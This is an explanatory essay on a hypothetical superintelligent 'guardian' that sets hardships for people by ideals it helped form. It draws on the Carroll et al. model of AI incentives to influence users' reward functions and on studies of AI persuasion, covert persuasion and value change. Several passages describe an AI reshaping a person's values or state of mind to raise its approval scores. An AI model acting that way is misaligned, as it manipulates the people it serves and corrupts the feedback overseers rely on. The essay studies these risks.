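# When an AI guardian tests people by ideals it helped to form

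## What is the problem with testing people by ideals an AI helped to form?

A guardian is a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, that wishes people well and has great power over the conditions of their lives. Such an AI might some day look after people much as parents look after children. It could keep them safe and comfortable, but it could also arrange hardships, or let them happen, so that people develop the character they admire. Such a hardship is a trial, and a person's ideal is their conception of who they ought to become. Theologians have long asked whether a benevolent power could have good reason to let people suffer for the sake of their character. A guardian complicates this question because it may have helped to form the ideals by which people judge what it does to them.

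Suppose Mara is forty and restores old clocks. Above all, she wants to be a patient person, who can stay with slow work and difficult people without turning bitter. Her AI guardian could keep anything from going wrong in her workshop, but it lets a replacement gear take eight months to arrive and steers towards her an apprentice who learns slowly and argues about everything. Mara knows it does this, and roughly why. Some evenings she is miserable. When a friend asks whether she wants the guardian to stop, she says no, because this is how she becomes the person she wants to be.

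The same guardian has been with her since she was small. It chose many of the stories she heard, found her teachers and praised her when she waited her turn. If it had chosen differently, she might have grown up admiring boldness, and she might now be thanking it for testing her with storms at sea.

### Why anyone would want such a guardian

The argument that trials build character predates computers. In *The Problem of Evil*, the philosopher of religion John Hick (1963) imagined a world where pain was impossible. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a robbed bank fills up again, and a falling climber floats to the ground. Hick argued that courage would have no point in such a world, and that nobody could even form the idea of generosity. He called it a "hedonistic paradise" and thought it the worst of all possible worlds for developing moral character. He described the actual world as a place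 of "soul-making", where free people grow by grappling with real difficulties. Hick was writing theodicy, which tries to justify God's goodness in the face of evil, but his claim about character does not depend on God.

It depends on a further premise, since a powerful enough being could skip the difficulty and make people patient from the start. According to Hemmingsen's *Soul-making and social progress* (2019), Hick answers that virtue won through a person's own choices under temptation has more intrinsic value than the same virtue received ready-made. Hick admitted that he could not establish this by argument and could only present it and hope that others found it as compelling as he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* notes a tension between this view and the belief that God's own virtues, which nobody thinks inferior, are not acquired. Mara agrees with Hick, and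 would refuse if her guardian offered to make her patient overnight by adjusting her brain.

That offer is less fanciful in the future that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that superintelligence arrives and goes well, human labour becomes obsolete, no practical purpose requires human effort, and human nature itself becomes malleable. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, the book's examples include tiny machines that condition the body during sleep, making exercise unnecessary, and brain editing that does the same for study. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom compared practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton. Needs such as paying the rent hold a life in shape, and it is unclear what would do so once they were gone.

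One remedy he discusses is artificial purpose, a goal that people set themselves together with limits on the means. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole, but only by hitting it with a club. Hammerton adds that on Bostrom's picture an AI could design such challenges for people. A trial is similar, but it is meant to change the player and may really hurt. Even for games, how much hurt to allow is an open question. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* discusses Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without rescue, where a climber on Everest would run a real risk of death. It asks what should happen if the climber, dying in a crevasse, shouts that she regrets her choice.

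Hick gives a reason to think that difficulty builds something worth having. Bostrom gives a reason to think that in a world run by capable machines, much of that difficulty would no longer arise on its own. If both are right, someone would have to supply the missing difficulty for people to keep its full benefit.

### Why the trials would fit the person

Hick thought that soul-making needs a world of general laws, which people learn to respect at their own risk, rather than a world of "special providences" in which God tailors events to individuals. In a world of general laws, hardship is not matched to the person who suffers it, and Hick conceded that calamity produces patience in some people and resentment or disintegration of character in others. Earp (2024), in *God and the Problem of Evil*, thinks this concession defeats Hick's account, at least as regards the amount and spread of suffering,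 because some people meet evil upon evil until they despair, and others meet hardly any. He compares three ways to raise children. A parent could pad every surface and serve ice cream all day, or leave out a bat and ball that the children might misuse, or poison their food now and then at random. A loving parent would choose the bat and ball, and a guardian that knew each child thoroughly could also adjust the difficulty to suit that child.

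So a guardian that wants to strengthen people without crushing them has a strong reason to tailor the amount of hardship. However, Hemmingsen suggests that a just and purposeful distribution of suffering might remove people's incentive to fight it, and Mara may well wonder whether to help a neighbour whose bad luck was chosen to suit them. The guardian also has to decide which traits the hardship should build, because the right amount is no use without that.

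The guardian could draw up a list of virtues and train everyone in them. That would be a form of perfectionism, the view that some traits and ways of life are good for people whether or not they want them, and a being with enormous power would be imposing it on people who disagree about what good character is. Letting each person supply the ideal seems to avoid this. In public policy, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the case for "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. The economist Robert Sugden reports that they said nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", not by the planner. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws a similar distinction in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. It contrasts methods that target one particular set of values with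 personalised assistants that target whatever preferences they infer in the user, and it criticises both for treating the target as fixed.

Mara's guardian is of the personalised kind. It did not decree patience for everyone. She wanted it.

### The argument in steps

1. What justifies Mara's trial is her ideal. The quarrelsome apprentice is acceptable because she wants to become patient, whatever the guardian may think of patience.
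2. Mara's ideal is partly the guardian's work.
3. So the justification of the trial is partly the guardian's work.

Economists call something endogenous when the system they are studying produces it. Endogenous ideals, in this sense, are ideals that people use to judge a guardian that helped to form them. Step 2 would probably hold for most people who grew up under a guardian. The Independent quotes Bostrom's remark that, once technology is mature, parents might slightly harm a child by doing some of the parenting themselves. If that is right, well-meaning parents would hand over much of their children's upbringing, and with it much of their influence on what their children come to admire.

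The conclusion is only that Mara's endorsement, her considered approval, is less useful as a check on the guardian. The trial may still be good for her, and patience may still be worth having. But if the guardian had raised a bold Mara and sent her out in storms, she would have endorsed her trials just as sincerely. A guardian that raised either Mara with its own convenience in mind could have won the same approval, so her approval can't be used to distinguish a good guardian from a bad one. This is as much a problem for an honest guardian as for its critics, because the guardian learns little about whether it has gone wrong by checking its work against her approval.

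*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes the general point more strongly, arguing that if people's preferences arise from a system's operation, satisfying them shapes people instead of serving them. This goes too far, because a good teacher does both. But an AI can influence more than preferences. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) divides alignment into the goals people give an AI and the feedback they give on whether it has met them, and argues that a close relationship with an AI shapes both. In Mara's case, the goal is her wish to be patient, and the feedback is her report that the trials are going well.

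The literature on nudges contains a smaller version of this problem. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes a passage on people who had no preference beforehand, so that what they like is "a product of the nudge". Afterwards they are happy, possibly grateful, and judge themselves better off, but the planner cannot claim to have served a preference they already had. A nudge usually affects one choice, whereas the guardian has spent decades shaping the standard by which Mara makes her choices. If it taught her to admire patience and then, thirty years later, deferred to her wish for patience, it may still have imposed a virtue from above.

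### Intended, foreseen and ambient influence

An ideal can be "partly the guardian's work" in different ways. The guardian may intend it, as when it decides when Mara is six that she will live better if she admires patience, and picks her stories to encourage this. It may foresee the ideal without intending it, as when it sends her to an old clockmaker because she loves mechanisms, knowing that she will come to admire his patience too. Or its influence may be ambient. The guardian does nothing to Mara in particular, but it runs the trams and keeps everyone fed, so nobody in the city has much reason to hurry, and her neighbours praise patience.

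The guardian's influence looks worst when it is intended. In Hick's example, a patient who acts on suggestions planted under hypnosis seems free, even to himself, but is not free in relation to the hypnotist. Similarly, Mara's ideal may be perfectly good for judging her apprentice or her own temper, and suspect only when she uses it to judge the guardian. The comparison is imperfect, because the hypnotist determines the patient's will completely, whereas the guardian has only helped to shape Mara's. Soul-making itself also gives a reason not to plant ideals. Ron (2026), in *A Luzzattian world-building theodicy*, argues that God would not implant in people a motivation to improve the world, because the work is worth more when they undertake it on their own initiative. For the same reason, a guardian that wants Mara's patience to be her own achievement should hesitate before giving her the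 wish to be patient.

Ambient influence is the hardest to object to, since no guardian could avoid it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from a survey of psychology, economics and social theory that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral. But the cases are harder to separate when the guardian is a superintelligence. It can predict much of what its trams and its food supply will do to people's ideals, so ambient influence tends to become foreseen influence. And if two clockmakers would teach Mara equally well, and the guardian knows which ideal she would pick up from each, it is hard to see how it could keep that knowledge from affecting its choice, unless it tossed a coin. The guardian is more responsible in some of the three histories than in others, but step 2 is true in all of them.

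### Why the problem is worse for ideals than for wants

An AI could influence any of a person's wants. Kanwal and Tran sort wants into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, the longer-term commitments that make up an identity, and abstract values. Ideals of character belong mainly to the identity layer, which includes people's preferences about which of their motives should govern how they act.

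Suppose the guardian had given Mara a craving for a certain kind of music, much as a weekend of YouTube recommendations can, according to Kanwal and Tran, turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. Mara could notice the craving, judge it against her ideal of the person she wants to be, and resist it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) relies on something like this when it denies that satisfying an induced preference amounts to flourishing, which it connects with commitments that are informed, open to revision and endorsed on reflection. This test is sensible for a craving. But if the ideal itself is the guardian's work, Mara would be checking for the guardian's influence using a standard the guardian had already shaped.

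Patience is an especially awkward case. When Mara begins to resent the eight-month wait, her ideal makes it easy to see the resentment as impatience, the fault the trial is meant to cure. An ideal of boldness would at least make her more willing to complain. Mara has other ideals, and her sense of fairness might lead her to think eight months is too long. But that helps only to the extent that the guardian hasn't shaped her sense of fairness too.

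### The reply that all ideals come from somewhere

If outside influence were enough to discredit an ideal, nobody would have any ideals left to judge by, because nobody invents their ideals from nothing. Without a guardian, Mara would have taken her ideals from her parents, her school and the people she met, and some of them would have shaped her on purpose. Kanwal and Tran trace deliberate shaping back to Aristotle, who held that moral education should train desire through habit, and they note that democratic theory still treats developing fairness and tolerance as a task for institutions. In a passage Earp quotes, Hick models God on a parent who wants children to grow in integrity and compassion and does not treat pleasure as the highest value. Such parents teach their children to admire compassion, and are pleased when the grown children thank them for it.

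The reply is right that step 2 cannot be a fault on its own. An answer to it has to find a difference between the guardian and an ordinary upbringing that bears on the use of ideals as a test. One possible difference is that parents do not usually control every standard by which their children will come to judge them, since grandparents, teachers and friends supply others. Another is that parents are clumsy, and children often end up admiring what their parents dislike. A guardian might have no rivals and make few mistakes. Yet a gifted tutor with a single pupil on a remote island would share some of these features, and few people would call that pupil's ideals worthless, so the answer must also explain why the differences matter. Finally, it must replace approval with an independent standard, which is a test of the guardian's choices whose result the guardian cannot secure by shaping the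 person.

If we accept the reply in full, Mara's endorsement settles the matter wherever her ideal came from. But then her endorsement would also settle it if her guardian had raised her to admire obedience to guardians, and she therefore endorsed every trial it set her, even the pointless ones.

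## How can trials fitted to a person's ideals end up changing them?

Mara's guardian had been shaping her since she was small, but even a guardian that arrives late can help form a person's ideals, because its trials can change the person. Suppose Mara instead grows up without a guardian, learns to admire patience from her parents and an old clockmaker, and gets a guardian only at forty. It accepts her ideal, has no opinion on whether patience is better than courage, and wants only to set trials that suit her. Those trials can still change what she admires.

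### A model of an AI that can change the person it serves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of situation mathematically. The model extends a standard tool, the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes an AI making one choice after another. An MDP has a set of states $S$, the ways the world might be, and a set of actions $A$. A transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function $R$ scores how good each step is. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over a number of steps $H$, called the horizon.

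In an ordinary MDP the reward function never changes. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has a whole family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person might be in:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of possible states of mind. Each $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the value a person in state of mind $\theta$ puts on action $a$ taking the world from $s$ to $s'$. The transition function $T$ now covers the person as well as the world, so an action can also change $\theta$. In Mara's case, $\theta$ is her ideal, and $T$ covers both whether the gear arrives and whether she still admires patience when it does.

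A single step can therefore have several values, depending on which $\theta$ we use to evaluate it. A policy is optimal with respect to one $\theta$ if it gives the largest expected sum when we evaluate every step with that $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ that the person could come to have. In that case, somebody has to decide which evaluations count before calling any policy the best.

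Their main example is a man called Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy videos or do nothing. In his natural state of mind, Bob values doing nothing at 10 and the videos at −100. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who values more videos at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the AI then does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. The natural Bob wants the AI never to show him the videos, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them, so no policy is best for both.

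Suppose the AI scores each step by Bob's state of mind at the time. This is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time do roughly this, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when he clicks. For Bob, over one step, showing videos scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. The totals are 0 and 20 over two steps, and 100 and 30 over three. From three steps on, the AI does best by converting Bob, although its only goal is to give him what he values at each moment.

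Most people would side with the natural Bob. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she hates the nudges. Once she has energy, she wants them, even for the times when she will be tired again. Many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana, so the numbers don't capture the difference between the two cases. A trial looks more like Diana's workout than Bob's videos, but a guardian that had only the numbers could not tell whether it was training Mara or converting her.

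### Mara over five periods

Suppose the guardian sets Mara one trial in each of five periods. It can send her to spend a season alone in a mountain hut with a broken tower clock, or it can send her on an expedition across the ice. Patient Mara values solitude at 6. She values an expedition at 2, because waiting out a storm in a tent takes some patience as well. But one expedition is enough to change her ideal to courage, and the change is permanent. Courageous Mara values an expedition at 10 and solitude at 1. The figures are invented, and the totals depend on which Mara does the scoring:

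| Whose ideal scores the trials | Solitude every time | Expeditions every time |
|---|---|---|
| Her ideal at each moment | 5 × 6 = 30 | 2 + 4 × 10 = 42 |
| Her final ideal | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Her first ideal | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 2 = 10 |

With momentary scoring, the guardian does best to send Mara onto the ice straight away. Over $H$ periods, expeditions score $2 + 10(H - 1)$ and solitude scores $6H$, a difference of $4H - 8$. Changing her therefore scores worse than leaving her as she is over one period, the same over two, and better over three or more. The guardian has no preference for courage and tells Mara no lies. After five periods, it could truthfully report that she had loved four of her five trials.

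Scoring by her final ideal is appealing because people often understand their lives better in retrospect, so the last evaluation might be the wisest. But it gives the earlier Mara no say, and Carroll and colleagues describe it as carte blanche for influence. Even if there is only one period, it favours changing her, because she evaluates the expedition after it has changed her and gives it 10, whereas solitude would have got 6. Scoring by her first ideal, which would keep her in the hut, is one of eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compare. They find that every one of them either invites unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious.

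These sums may be meaningless, because a 10 from courageous Mara may not be worth more than a 6 from patient Mara. If we halve all of courageous Mara's values, expeditions score 2 + 4 × 5 = 22 under momentary scoring, and solitude wins with 30. The case for changing her then depends on how the two versions' scores compare, and nobody knows how to measure that. Carroll and colleagues share this doubt and count it against momentary scoring. A defender of momentary scoring could reply that if the converted Bob does get so much more out of life, perhaps the AI should convert him.

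Another example is harder to defend. In an ordinary state, a person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In an altered state, which lasts only as long as the AI keeps influencing them, they value inaction at 25 and influence at 20. In both states the person would rather the AI did nothing. Yet under momentary scoring the AI should influence them at every step except the last, because that keeps them in the altered state, where both options score higher. A guardian could do the same by teaching Mara to admire gratitude, which might raise her marks even for trials she would rather have gone without.

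### Why looking further ahead does not solve it

Theorem 1 in Carroll and colleagues' paper generalises the arithmetic. It applies to a deterministic DR-MDP with finitely many states and actions and exactly two reward functions. The person starts with one reward function, switches to the other only if the AI takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and never switches back. Suppose that after the switch some policy achieves a long-run average of momentary reward that exceeds, by more than some positive amount $\epsilon$, the highest average any policy can achieve without the switch. Then every optimal policy changes the person whenever the horizon is long enough.

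The AI can gain by changing a person because the loss occurs once, while the benefit recurs at every later step. For Mara, the average value per period is 10 if the AI changes her and 6 if it doesn't. Even if patient Mara valued her first expedition at −1,000, changing her would produce a higher total after 253 periods, or less than five years of weekly trials.

The theorem's conditions are strict. Bob doesn't meet them, because he recovers when the AI leaves him alone. Real people don't either, because they have more than two possible ideals and sometimes return to old ones. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and Bob's AI had reason to convert him even though he didn't meet them. If Mara's courage faded between expeditions, a guardian with momentary scoring might send her on more of them.

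This is a problem for some sensible advice about AI. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises developers for relying on short-term signals, such as users' ratings of a conversation, and calls for methods that consider long-term well-being. *Position* (2026) argues that AI should serve the values people aspire to, not the preferences they reveal, and that developers should judge it by outcomes instead of approval. Both descriptions could fit Mara's guardian. Neither paper recommends momentary scoring, but a guardian needs some measure of how well Mara's life is going, and an obvious choice is her own ratings of it over the years. The further ahead the guardian looks, the more time there is for a change in Mara, including a change in her aspirations, to raise those ratings.

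A guardian that looked only one step ahead would not be safe either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click at once but loses the user's trust later, so an AI with a short horizon chooses it and one with a longer horizon may not. They mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A short-sighted guardian might likewise flatter Mara about her patience every evening and never notice that she was becoming vain.

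The guardian can change a person without planning to. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person's reward function would have developed if the AI had done nothing, so their definition includes side effects. If an AI were rewarded only for behaving at random, and random behaviour happened to change people, it would still have what they call an incentive for influence, even though the change played no part in choosing its policy. Similarly, Mara's guardian might choose the expedition because the hut has a leaking roof, and the trip would change her as much as if the guardian had intended it to.

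### How a trial could change an ideal

In the example, one expedition turns a patient woman into a courageous one, but this is only an assumption. Whether trials really change ideals is a question for psychology, and most of the research is about how people value options, activities and groups, not who they want to become.

The simplest way trials can change a person's ideals is through practice. In a variant of the cooking game Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues suppose that each time a player does a task, the weight they place on it moves halfway to 1. A player who cares only about delivering finished dishes starts with a weight of 0 on carrying onions, and after carrying two, the weight is 0.75. Each dish needs three onions, so a player who likes carrying them gets more reward along the way. A robot partner scored on the player's reward at each moment therefore has an incentive to block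 the plates until the player gives in and carries onions.

Some evidence supports this sort of drift. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people who had chosen between two options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Later research found that this happens mostly when the original preference is weak or uncertain. *A Behavioral Perspective for Improving Exercise Adherence* cites many studies in which people who committed to a behaviour later brought their attitudes into line with it. If ideals change in the same way, trials should have more effect on a teenager who is trying out ideals than on a woman who has admired patience for thirty years.

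Practice can also change Mara's ideals without replacing patience. She admires generosity too, though less. If her guardian fits every trial to her strongest ideal, she practices only patience, and all her rewards, including the moment when the tower clock strikes again, come from being patient rather than generous. After ten years, patience may be almost the only thing she admires in herself, because the guardian fitted her trials so well.

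A guardian also has to find out what Mara's ideals are, and asking her can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran describe research suggesting that people often form their preferences when asked. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the odds are identical. Preferences also vary with whether people choose between options, rate them or price them. So Mara might give one answer if the guardian asks how she wants to treat her apprentice, and another if it asks what she would regret never having dared to do. Changing one answer is much less than changing an ideal, but if the guardian builds a year of trials on that answer, practice could turn a passing remark into a lasting commitment.

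Once the guardian has a name for what Mara admires, the name can hold her in place. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models this kind of pull. The user has values $V$, and the assistant has an estimate of them, $M$, which it keeps updating towards $V$. The assistant's influence then changes the user's values by

$$\Delta V = \alpha (M - V)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the influence. Because $M$ is an average over the user's past, it lags behind a user who is changing, and the assistant pulls them back towards what they used to value. The equation is an assumption, not a finding, but it is easy to picture. If Mara began to admire courage of her own accord, a guardian that kept telling her how patient she was, and kept choosing trials for a patient woman, would make it harder for her to change. Here the guardian's influence lies in the change that doesn't happen.

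The people in a trial may also change a person's ideals. The guardian will presumably choose somebody brave to lead the expedition, and Mara will watch that person at close quarters for weeks. Kanwal and Tran cite the sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who argued that desires spread by imitation, and later work on how social networks determine which people and behaviours each of us encounters. They also note that adolescents are especially sensitive to their peers. This makes it plausible that a guardian could change ideals by choosing companions, but gives little indication of how large the effect would be, or whether Mara would still admire the expedition leader a year after coming home.

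### Valuing what one has suffered for

The last way a trial can change someone's ideals depends on hardship. Psychologists use the term effort justification for people's tendency to value something more because they worked or suffered for it. *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* describes the classic 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills. Women joining a discussion group first had to read sexual material aloud, which was very embarrassing in one condition and only slightly embarrassing in another. They then listened to the group discussing sexual behaviour in animals. Those who had the more embarrassing initiation rated the group more highly.

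The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together. People don't like to think they suffered for something worthless, so they decide it was worth something. *Counterfinality* offers a rival explanation, in which a means seems more effective when it damages some other goal, such as avoiding humiliation. If Mara comes home with frostbite, dissonance might lead her to prize courage more. On the rival account, she might only become more convinced that frostbite is a good way to gain courage. She would endorse the trial more strongly in either case, but her ideal would have changed only in the first.

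Outside the laboratory the effect is harder to find, even in hazing, where groups put new members through unpleasant ordeals. In *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed six groups of recruits through an American fraternity's induction. The recruits filled in five surveys over about ten weeks, rating how harsh and how much fun the induction was. Cimino and Thomas found little support for the idea that severity builds solidarity. According to The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022), Cimino said that severity had slight positive links with solidarity, but that fun "dwarfed" them. The study covers one fraternity, and loyalty to a group is not an ideal of character, but it suggests that if Mara comes back devoted to courage, it may be because she enjoyed the trial.

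Studies that look at what an ordeal meant to people find stronger links. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* reports a survey of 380 American veterans of the Vietnam War. Those who had shared more suffering in combat felt somewhat more at one with their group (a correlation of 0.20). Among 146 past and current members of fraternities and sororities, that feeling had a correlation of 0.43 with how much people thought their initiation had defined who they were. This second measure is closer to ideals, since a trial is supposed to help define who Mara is. But a correlation can't show which came first, and people who already love their fraternity may look back on the initiation as a turning point.

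There are also doubts about the underlying theory. In *Sour grapes and sweet victories*, the force people exerted had no consistent effect on how much they valued items. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because the force was mostly set for participants and so revealed little about what the items were worth. Nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories took part in a repeat of another well-known dissonance experiment, in which people act against their own beliefs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that the results cast doubt on that design. Sleegers et al. (2024), who ran the repeat, agree in *When replication fails* that it does not disprove the theory. The repeat also did not test effort justification.

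If suffering makes people value what they suffer for, Mara's consent may not protect her. *Explaining Lifelong Loyalty* calls the evidence on bad experiences and group bonding mixed, and describes experiments in which failure or defeat brought groups closer together only when members had a good deal of choice about the task or were already committed to the group. The participants were undergraduates and schoolgirls in groups formed for the experiments, so the result may not extend to expeditions. But dissonance theory predicts something similar, because people forced into an ordeal have a ready excuse for having gone through it. Mara lacks that excuse, since she agreed to her ordeal and it served an ideal she already held.

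The effects in these studies are often small, but they are mostly averages over people who went through the same experience. A guardian deals with one person for years, so it can learn which companions Mara imitates and which hardships she comes home proud of. Even a slight push may add up if it comes every month in the same direction. The guardian could also use this knowledge to choose trials that wouldn't change her ideals, but momentary or final scoring would give it no reason to prefer them.

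## Do present AI systems shape what people value?

Some present AI systems already do parts of a guardian's job, though none can send anyone across the ice. They ask people what they value, coach them towards it, argue with them, and advise them on how to live. Researchers have begun to measure how this affects people's opinions, such as a view about a tax, and less often their goals, such as exercising every day. Mara's patience is an ideal, so these findings bear on it only indirectly.

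### Coaching people towards their own values

GROW, a chatbot for university students, is a guardian on a very small scale. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes three phases of coaching. In the introduction, the coach asks about the student's studies, personality and ways of coping with stress. It then goes through four areas of life: work or education, relationships, personal growth or health, and leisure. In each, the student says what matters to them and rates from 1 to 7 how close their recent actions come to it. In the goal-setting phase, the coach helps the student turn a vague wish into a specific goal with a deadline. In one example, a student who wants less stress decides to play guitar for ten minutes a day for a week and to keep the guitar near her bed. In the active coaching phase, students report back, and if they are struggling, the coach reminds them of the value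 behind the goal or suggests a smaller step.

The same system therefore draws out the student's values, helps set the goals and displays how well the two match. A student who gives herself 3 out of 7 for "being successful" could improve the displayed match equally well by working harder or by coming to think of success as something more modest.

Thirty students tried GROW for a week, with the last three days optional, and 87% found it helpful for their goals. Their average well-being hardly changed in the first half of the study and rose by about 0.45 points in the second, but without a control group we can't tell whether GROW caused the rise. Shah and colleagues measured well-being and ease of use but not change in values, although the coach had recorded every student's values at the start and could have asked again. One student said the display "helped me adjust my priorities", which may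 describe a change in values. Another complained that the coach always agreed and wished it asked more questions. A coach that always agrees could entrench the ideals people already have, though it probably won't give them new ones.

Another kind of system shows people an improved version of themselves. Qing He and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, put participants' faces onto videos of fitter people doing wall-sits and crunches. Participants chose the body type they wanted from those the researchers had filmed, and watched the videos before exercising each day. In a one-week study of 28 people, the videos helped with crunches but not reliably with wall-sits. Encouragement in a clone of their own voice did not reliably help with either exercise.

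A second study followed 31 people for up to four weeks. By the final week, the people who watched the videos had improved since their first day by about 30 percentage points more than the control group in both exercises. But after about two weeks they were no longer improving faster than the control group, and much of their extra enjoyment had gone.

These results concern progress towards a goal, but one questionnaire came closer to measuring an ideal. It measured "wishful identification", or how much people wanted to be like the figure in the video. Identification kept rising throughout the four weeks, and He and colleagues think the participants had made the figure into a standard for themselves. If so, an AI-made image had strengthened an ideal of the body, though not one of character. But the control group had no figure to identify with, so four weeks of exercise might have had the same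 effect without the videos. Only 15 of the 31 participants were left at the end, and the average may have risen because people who cared less about the figure dropped out. He and colleagues checked that those who left the video group had not started out less motivated or less fit, but they did not check identification.

### Open persuasion

Persuasion experiments have been much larger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed nearly 19,000 conversations with about 6,900 people. In their experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about a quarter of an hour, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters moved people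 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. More information is a good way to change someone's mind about a policy they know little about. It would less obviously change Mara's ideal, since she doesn't lack facts about patience. A donation doesn't show that the donor's ideals changed, because the donor may have been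 generous all along.

These effects fade, but not immediately. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on two earlier studies of political views. David Rand, a senior author of both, said that after a month, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

### Hidden persuasion

In most persuasion experiments, researchers assign people to talk with an AI that openly argues for something. A guardian could instead make occasional remarks over many years. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something like this on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

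Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The chatbot in this experiment had eight weeks and a fixed target, and it achieved almost nothing. This is some evidence against the fear that an AI could gradually change people's views through hints too small to notice. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments either, although every political campaign has access to the technology. A lack of skill does not seem to be the reason, since Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models outperform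 campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that a chatbot can't force its users to have an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger.

A guardian could get round this limit. It controls much of what comes up in Mara's life, and if it sends her a quarrelsome apprentice, patience will come up every day. It could start when she was six and had no settled view, so it would not have to argue against what she already thought, as the chatbot did. It could also use companions and experiences as well as words. A guardian no more persuasive than today's chatbots could do all this, and a superintelligence would presumably be much more persuasive.

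The study also can't show what hidden influence would do over a lifetime, because one measurement after eight weeks can't establish whether small effects accumulate. If opinion kept moving by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, the effect of hidden argument would exceed that of the single open conversation in about 20 months. If instead the effect of each push halved every month, as in Rand's figure for Britain, the total would level off at about 0.05 standard deviations.

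The result for open conversation may matter more for a guardian, which could simply tell Mara why it thinks patience is worth admiring. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this view, an honest argument for patience would be acceptable. But people may not inspect an AI's reasons closely. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, though an AI wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they thought it could not change its mind, and they were persuaded more. Mara might likewise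 accept her guardian's case for patience because arguing with it seemed pointless.

### Moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring values. In it, 53 young people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them, arguing for leniency if they had given a rating above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For acts they had first judged mildly, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the chat and was 4.7 two weeks later. For acts they had judged severely, it fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings hardly changed for acts they had discussed only with a neutral chatbot.

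The chatbot always pushed participants towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation. They also believe participants didn't notice the influence, but they infer this from participants finding both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

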